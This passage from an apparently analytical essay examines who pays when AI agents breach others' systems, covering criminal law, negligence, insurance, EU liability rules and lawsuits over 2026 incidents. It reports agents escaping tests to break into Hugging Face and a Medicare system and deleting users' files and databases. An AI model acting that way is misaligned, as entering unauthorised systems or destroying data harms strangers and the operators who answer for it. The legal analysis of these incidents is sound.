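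However, the offence as described covers only the company "responsible for developing" the model. The accounting-software firm only rented its model, so it would escape liability despite its own carelessness. The offence should cover operators as well. Its reach also depends on what counts as harmful conduct. Albanese called the Medicare incident minor but did not say whether it would have broken the new laws, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026).

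Mills reports that US Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to extend the CFAA to "AI agent operators". Naming operators would achieve little if prosecutors still had to prove that the operators intended the access. Bailey doubts that amending the Act would help, partly because computer crime laws are supposed to be neutral about technology. Krook would go further and make developers strictly liable (liable without proof of a guilty mind) for public harm and systemic risks. Users would be strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, and anyone who knowingly bypassed a model's safeguards would commit an offence based on intent. Strict liability would remove the need to prove intent, but it would also punish operators who took the best possible precautions.

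### Would prosecution drive breaches into hiding?

Much of what the public knows about these breaches comes from voluntary disclosure. Under Kajunju's argument, a company's lawyers may advise it to stop looking for breaches, because each one it finds would help a prosecutor show what it knew before the next. A test of reasonable steps would reduce this risk, because failing to look would count against the company.

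Mondaq advises companies to record who approved each reduction in safeguards, what risks they considered and what containment they relied on, because a company can use a documented analysis to defend itself against a charge of recklessness. Prosecutors could also use that record to convict a manager who noted a security hole and went ahead anyway. That seems a fair risk to ask managers to take, and the affected party could also use the record to identify who approved the reduction.

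The Australian review suggests protections for companies that report, modeled on the existing "Limited Use" rules. Those rules restrict how agencies may use information that companies give them about cyberattacks, but they don't grant immunity from prosecution. A sensible version would stop prosecutors from using the report itself as evidence but let them build a case from other sources. The protection should also lapse if the company waits too long to report. OpenAI would have lost it in the Medicare case under any short deadline.

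Safety testing is harder to protect. Developers need to test models without their usual safeguards, and if every escape might lead to a criminal charge, they may run fewer tests and release models they understand less well. Walsh proposes disconnecting the computer from the internet. That would work for most hacking tests, but the agent in the Medicare case had been asked to look up public spending figures, which it could hardly do offline. For tests like that, prosecutors could publish a policy on when they won't bring charges. The US Justice Department already has such a policy, which Bailey helped develop, for outside researchers who look for security flaws in good faith. A similar policy for AI tests could require live monitoring, a written list of permitted systems and a quick warning to anyone whose system the agent enters.

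## Who pays for the damage?

An affected party can claim compensation even if prosecutors never bring a charge. In a civil case it usually has to show only that its account is more likely true than not, and a negligence claim requires carelessness rather than intent. Victims can also sue under computer-crime statutes such as the CFAA, which allows civil claims by companies that have lost at least $5,000. But the company has to prove intentional access, just as a prosecutor would, and the Act rules out claims for negligently designed software. Most claims over a runaway agent would therefore rest on negligence.

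### Negligence: duty, breach, causation and loss

The claimant has to prove that the defendant owed it a duty of care and breached that duty, and that the breach caused a loss the law compensates.

It is uncertain whether an operator owes the affected party a duty of care, because the two are usually strangers. Courts are usually reluctant to make anyone pay for failing to control someone else. In 1962, however, seven boys from a British youth detention centre escaped from a camp on an island, allegedly while their supervisors slept, and damaged a yacht. The House of Lords held in *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970) that the supervisors could owe the yacht's owner a duty, since boys trying to leave an island would obviously take a boat. A hacking agent with a route to the internet is in a similar position to the boys. But few people had boats near the island, whereas an agent can reach almost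 any computer, so a court may hesitate to create a duty to everyone online.

American courts sometimes assess breach with a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. The case concerned a barge that broke loose after its attendant had been away for 21 hours. A defendant who omits a precaution is careless if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm without it, and L is the size of the harm. Suppose the accounting-software firm in the invented case could have blocked its agent from signing in to unlisted systems for $300 per job, and a break-in would cost the victim $600,000. If the probability is 1 in 10,000, the expected harm is $60 and the firm can reasonably do without the block. At 1 in 500, the expected harm is $1,200 and the firm is careless.

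Earlier incidents change how likely a reasonable operator would assume a breach to be. After Anthropic's July disclosure, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler wrote that two such reports in nine days did not establish an industry pattern, but did show that the risk was "no longer hypothetical". In January, an operator could plausibly have assumed a probability of 1 in 10,000. By December, that figure would be hard to defend for a hacking test, given how often AISI's agents had overstepped in July. Matching invoices is much less risky, but the Medicare breach also began with an ordinary request, and the developer had a report about stray passwords.

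The kind of harm has to be foreseeable, but not every detail, which is closer to Thompson's standard than to Matthias's. Lawyers can still argue about how to define the kind of harm. The OECD entry *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* describes developers' reports that the model had destroyed their data, despite earlier warnings from OpenAI. Those reports put operators on notice that an agent may delete its own user's files, but give them less reason to expect it to break into another company.

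California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system carried out the break-in autonomously. They aren't automatically liable, because they can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that somebody else was at fault, or that the harm would have happened regardless of their conduct.

The haulier also needs evidence, but the software firm deleted the transcript long before the haulier's lawyers wrote. If a party destroys evidence when it expects a lawsuit, courts can assume the evidence would have hurt its case, but routine deletion before anyone knew of the breach usually doesn't justify that assumption.

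Loss may be the hardest element to satisfy. American and English courts generally refuse compensation in negligence for purely financial loss, meaning loss that doesn't follow from an injury or from damage to the claimant's property. California's Supreme Court applied this rule in 2019 to businesses that lost customers during a long gas leak near Los Angeles. When an agent copies a file, the original is still there, so a court might find that nothing was damaged. The haulier would reply that it had to rebuild a server it could no longer trust.

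### Is an agent like an employee?

Employers pay for wrongs that their employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. If courts extended this vicarious liability to software, the haulier would not have to prove that the software firm was careless. There is a good case for this, because the firm profits from the agent's work, sets its limits and can insure against its mistakes. But vicarious liability makes one person liable for another's wrong, and software has no legal duties to breach. Courts also exempt employers when an employee was acting for their own purposes. The bookkeeper's agent was still trying to finish its job when it signed in, so that exemption would probably not help the firm.

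A court could reach a similar result by treating the agent's actions as the company's own. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that its chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own statements, and ordered the airline to compensate a passenger the chatbot had misinformed. The ruling gives the haulier only weak support, because the passenger was a customer, the sum was about C$800, and the tribunal found the airline itself negligent. Insurers have faced the same question. According to Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026), a commercial property firm tried to insure its agent as a regular employee and had to buy a special policy instead.

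### The EU directive that applies from December 9

Europe is about to make it easier, mainly for consumers, to claim compensation for defective software. Member states have until December 9, 2026, to apply a new Product Liability Directive that treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) explains that a claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not fault. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) says that a company selling an agent under its own brand is liable like a manufacturer. The software firm could therefore be liable even though it only rents the model.

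The directive also addresses the evidence problem. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with safeguards for trade secrets, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). If the defendant doesn't comply, the court presumes the product was defective. It can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely. The defendant can rebut these presumptions.

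Almost none of this would help the haulier. Only natural persons can claim, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026), so Hugging Face and Services Australia are excluded too. The directive covers the destruction or corruption of data that isn't used professionally, but the agent copied business records. ActuIA adds that the directive doesn't cover lost money. A family whose photographs an agent erased would have a much stronger claim.

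The directive also covers only products that reach the market or enter service after December 9, so it can't apply to the breaches of 2026. It might not cover a research model that a company never intends to release.

Germany has taken significant steps towards implementing the EU's new product liability directive, while Spain is at an early stage, according to Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Matheson found that Ireland had not published a draft law by December 4, although its government expected to meet the deadline. In Britain, the Law Commission has proposed similar rules and is taking comments until January 14, 2027.

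The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have suited the haulier better. It would have applied to claims based on fault, including claims by companies. Courts could have ordered disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a defendant's fault had caused what the system did. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviews Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, who discusses the gaps this left. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by late October, the centrist parties that support the Commission's president were split over whether to bring liability rules back.

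Italy already has a decree, in force since September 30, that lets anyone harmed by an AI system seek disclosure of evidence, rely on a rebuttable presumption of causation, and claim directly against the defendant's liability insurer, according to Mondaq's *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework*. An Italian haulier would have a much better chance of compensation than an Irish one.

### Contracts that the victim never signed

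The companies behind an agent usually divide the risk among themselves by contract. Business software contracts commonly exclude liability for lost profits and cap the supplier's liability at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms had such caps in 2025. Suppliers also promise to cover certain claims by outsiders, but these promises, called indemnities, have mainly concerned intellectual property when AI developers give them. In return, customers often promise to cover claims that arise from the products they build.

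Other businesses are starting to address AI agents in their terms. ActuIA reports that JPMorgan makes clients bear the losses their AI agents cause. Anthropic and Irregular have not made public how they agreed to share the cost of a breach.

The haulier hasn't agreed to any of these terms, so a cap in the contract between the developer and the software firm doesn't limit what the haulier can claim from either of them. The haulier usually can't enforce their indemnities, either. Lowenstein Sandler advises companies to require suppliers to report incidents that spread from the supplier's systems to the customer's. This helps only when the companies already deal with each other. The haulier could have asked the wholesaler for such a clause, but the company whose name matched Irregular's fictional target had no reason to have heard of Irregular.

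### What insurers will cover

Many affected parties can get money fastest from their own insurer. Cyber policies typically pay to investigate a break-in and restore systems, and they cover income lost in the meantime. The law firm Stewarts argues in *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026) that typical wording covers unauthorised access whether the intruder is a person or a program, and that exclusions for an attack like the one on Hugging Face are not yet common.

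The operator has a weaker claim on its insurance. Its professional liability policy generally requires a wrongful act, and Stewarts doubts that showing an agent has "gone rogue" would be enough without proof that the operator failed to take reasonable steps. Many policies also exclude intentional acts. The firm thinks operators should argue that this exclusion doesn't cover an agent's "deliberate" attack, because intent is a human state of mind. AB 316 wouldn't prevent an operator from making this argument to its insurer, since the law only limits the operator's defence against the victim.

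General liability policies are becoming narrower. In January, the body that drafts much of the standard US policy wording released an optional exclusion for injury, property damage and advertising claims caused by generative AI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026).

Most AI exclusions are in policies other than cyber insurance. Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* found in August that cyber insurers were mostly clarifying their wording rather than adding exclusions. That can be consistent with what Erin Kenneally told Hinton (2026) in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*, which is that insurers in general were excluding AI from policies faster than they were adding cover for it. Her company sells insurers evidence for pricing AI risk, so it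 benefits from concern about this. If this pattern continues, victims' insurers will pay for more break-ins and operators' insurers will pay for fewer.

Cyber policies have gaps as well. In April, a coding agent deleted the production databases of a company called PocketOS in nine seconds, using a valid access token. A policy that covers damage by intruders may not pay for that, because there was no intruder. Infosecurity Magazine also warns that a policy with a $5 million limit may pay only $500,000 for an AI claim.

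Insurers worry most about one fault causing losses at many companies. Insurance works when losses are largely independent, because many customers' premiums can then pay for a few customers' claims. Artzt and deVadoss's *Agentic AI and the law* points out that an agent can cheaply repeat one attack on thousands of targets with the same weakness. An executive at the insurance broker Aon said the industry could absorb a single $400 million loss, but not 10,000 claims traced to one AI provider's error.

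### Following a $600,000 loss

Suppose the haulier and the software firm are both in California, and the haulier's losses are as follows.

| Loss | Amount |
|---|---|
| Investigating the break-in and rebuilding the server | $180,000 |
| Legal advice and letters to forty customers | $60,000 |
| Profit lost during two days offline | $160,000 |
| Profit lost when two customers leave | $200,000 |
| Total | $600,000 |

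The haulier's cyber policy covers the first three items, which come to $400,000. After a $50,000 deductible, the insurer pays $350,000, which leaves the haulier $250,000 short. If the insurer counted the login and the copying as separate events, the haulier might have to pay the deductible twice.

The haulier then sues the software firm for the full $600,000, and the haulier's insurer has a right to recover its payout. Suppose the court finds the firm careless for not restricting the agent's logins and accepts that the haulier's server was damaged, but rejects the $200,000 claimed for lost customers as too remote. It also reduces the remaining $400,000 by 20%, to $320,000, because someone at the haulier sent a password in a message and nobody changed it. If the haulier and its insurer divide the award in proportion to what each paid towards the $400,000, the insurer gets $280,000 and the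 haulier $40,000.

The software firm's liability policy excludes AI, so the firm pays the award itself. It has a good claim against the developer, which never passed on the evaluator's report, but their contract caps that claim at a year's fees, or $90,000.

| Who bears the loss | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Haulier | $210,000 | 35% |
| Haulier's insurer | $70,000 | 12% |
| Software firm | $230,000 | 38% |
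| Developer | $90,000 | 15% |

The haulier won its case but still bears over a third of the loss, not counting legal fees, which each side usually pays for itself in American courts. If the court had treated the whole loss as purely financial, the haulier would have borne $250,000 and its insurer $350,000. Without insurance, the haulier would then have borne the whole loss.

The haulier could also sue the developer directly, and the $90,000 cap would not apply. It would have to prove that the developer was careless, and the undisclosed report would be good evidence of that. Suing the developer wouldn't increase the award, but it would give the haulier another way to recover the money if the software firm couldn't pay.

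### Lawsuits over the 2026 breaches

As of early December, no organisation whose systems an agent breached in 2026 is publicly known to have sued or settled. In July, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for full records of the agents' activity and $100 million worth of computing power for work on security tools, according to Jacobs in *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*. OpenAI had not publicly agreed to either request at the time. What Delangue asked for may have been worth more to Hugging Face than a negligence claim, which would have been limited to losses the company could prove.

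The first known suit over the attack came from an outsider, a New York non-profit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. On September 29, it asked a San Francisco court to bar OpenAI and its agents from entering computer systems without permission. The suit relies on California's anti-hacking and unfair competition laws and cites AB 316, but seeks no damages, according to *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit". The weakest part of the case is probably the group's claim that it was injured. The group says it had to divert resources to educating regulators and the public about the hack, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*, but informing people about such dangers is close to its normal work.

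California's suit of November 16 avoids this problem because the state can sue on the public's behalf. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the July attack "entirely foreseeable", saying OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state alleges unfair competition and a public nuisance, which is a harm to a whole community. It wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

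The state also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If a court counted 80 losses of control as one violation each, the two named defendants would owe $400,000 in total, less than OpenAI was spending per day to search its old records. The state could argue for counting each agent or each misleading statement, which would produce a far larger figure. Penalties would go to public funds, not to Hugging Face. No court has ruled on the claims.

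A third case goes well beyond the breaches. On November 12, non-profits sued five AI companies to freeze the development of advanced AI that can escape human control, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development* (Atkins, 2026).

### Should operators pay without proof of fault?

Under strict liability, the operator would pay for the damage its agent caused, however careful it had been. The best argument for this is that Hand's formula leaves out how many risky jobs operators run. Suppose operators run a million jobs a year like the bookkeeper's, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $600,000 break-in. None of them is careless to omit the $300 block, but together they cause about 100 break-ins and $60 million of damage a year, and under negligence rules the victims get nothing. The economist Steven Shavell showed in 1980 that these rules give people too little reason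 to limit a risky activity, because people who do it carefully pay nothing for the harm it causes. Strict liability would give operators a reason to run fewer risky jobs and to take precautions that no claimant would think to ask about. Victims would also not have to prove carelessness with records that the operator controls.

There is also a strong argument for fault-based liability, because several parties can prevent a break-in. If the operator always pays in full, the developer has less reason to disclose a dangerous tendency and the haulier has less reason to change its passwords. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by lowering awards when the victim was careless and letting operators recover money from developers. A harder problem is that safety tests benefit everyone, but the company that runs them would pay the full cost of an accident. That could discourage testing, as the threat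 of prosecution could.

Strict liability also achieves little if the operator can't pay or buy insurance. Nuclear power companies had this problem in the 1950s, when no insurer would provide unlimited cover for an accident. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which limited operators' liability and added public money to the private insurance they had to carry. A similar scheme for AI could require large developers to carry insurance and contribute to a common fund similar to the one Danaher suggests.

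I would not apply one rule to every operator.

The case for strict liability is strongest when a company deliberately removes an agent's safeguards and tells it to hack, because the company chooses a risk that strangers bear. American courts already apply strict liability to blasting with explosives. That doctrine concerns physical harm, so legislators would have to extend it to data and financial loss.

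A presumption of fault seems fairer for the software firm, which used an ordinary product for an ordinary job. The firm would have to pay unless it could show that it had taken reasonable care. It would need its records to do so, which would have given it a good reason to keep the transcript beyond day 35.
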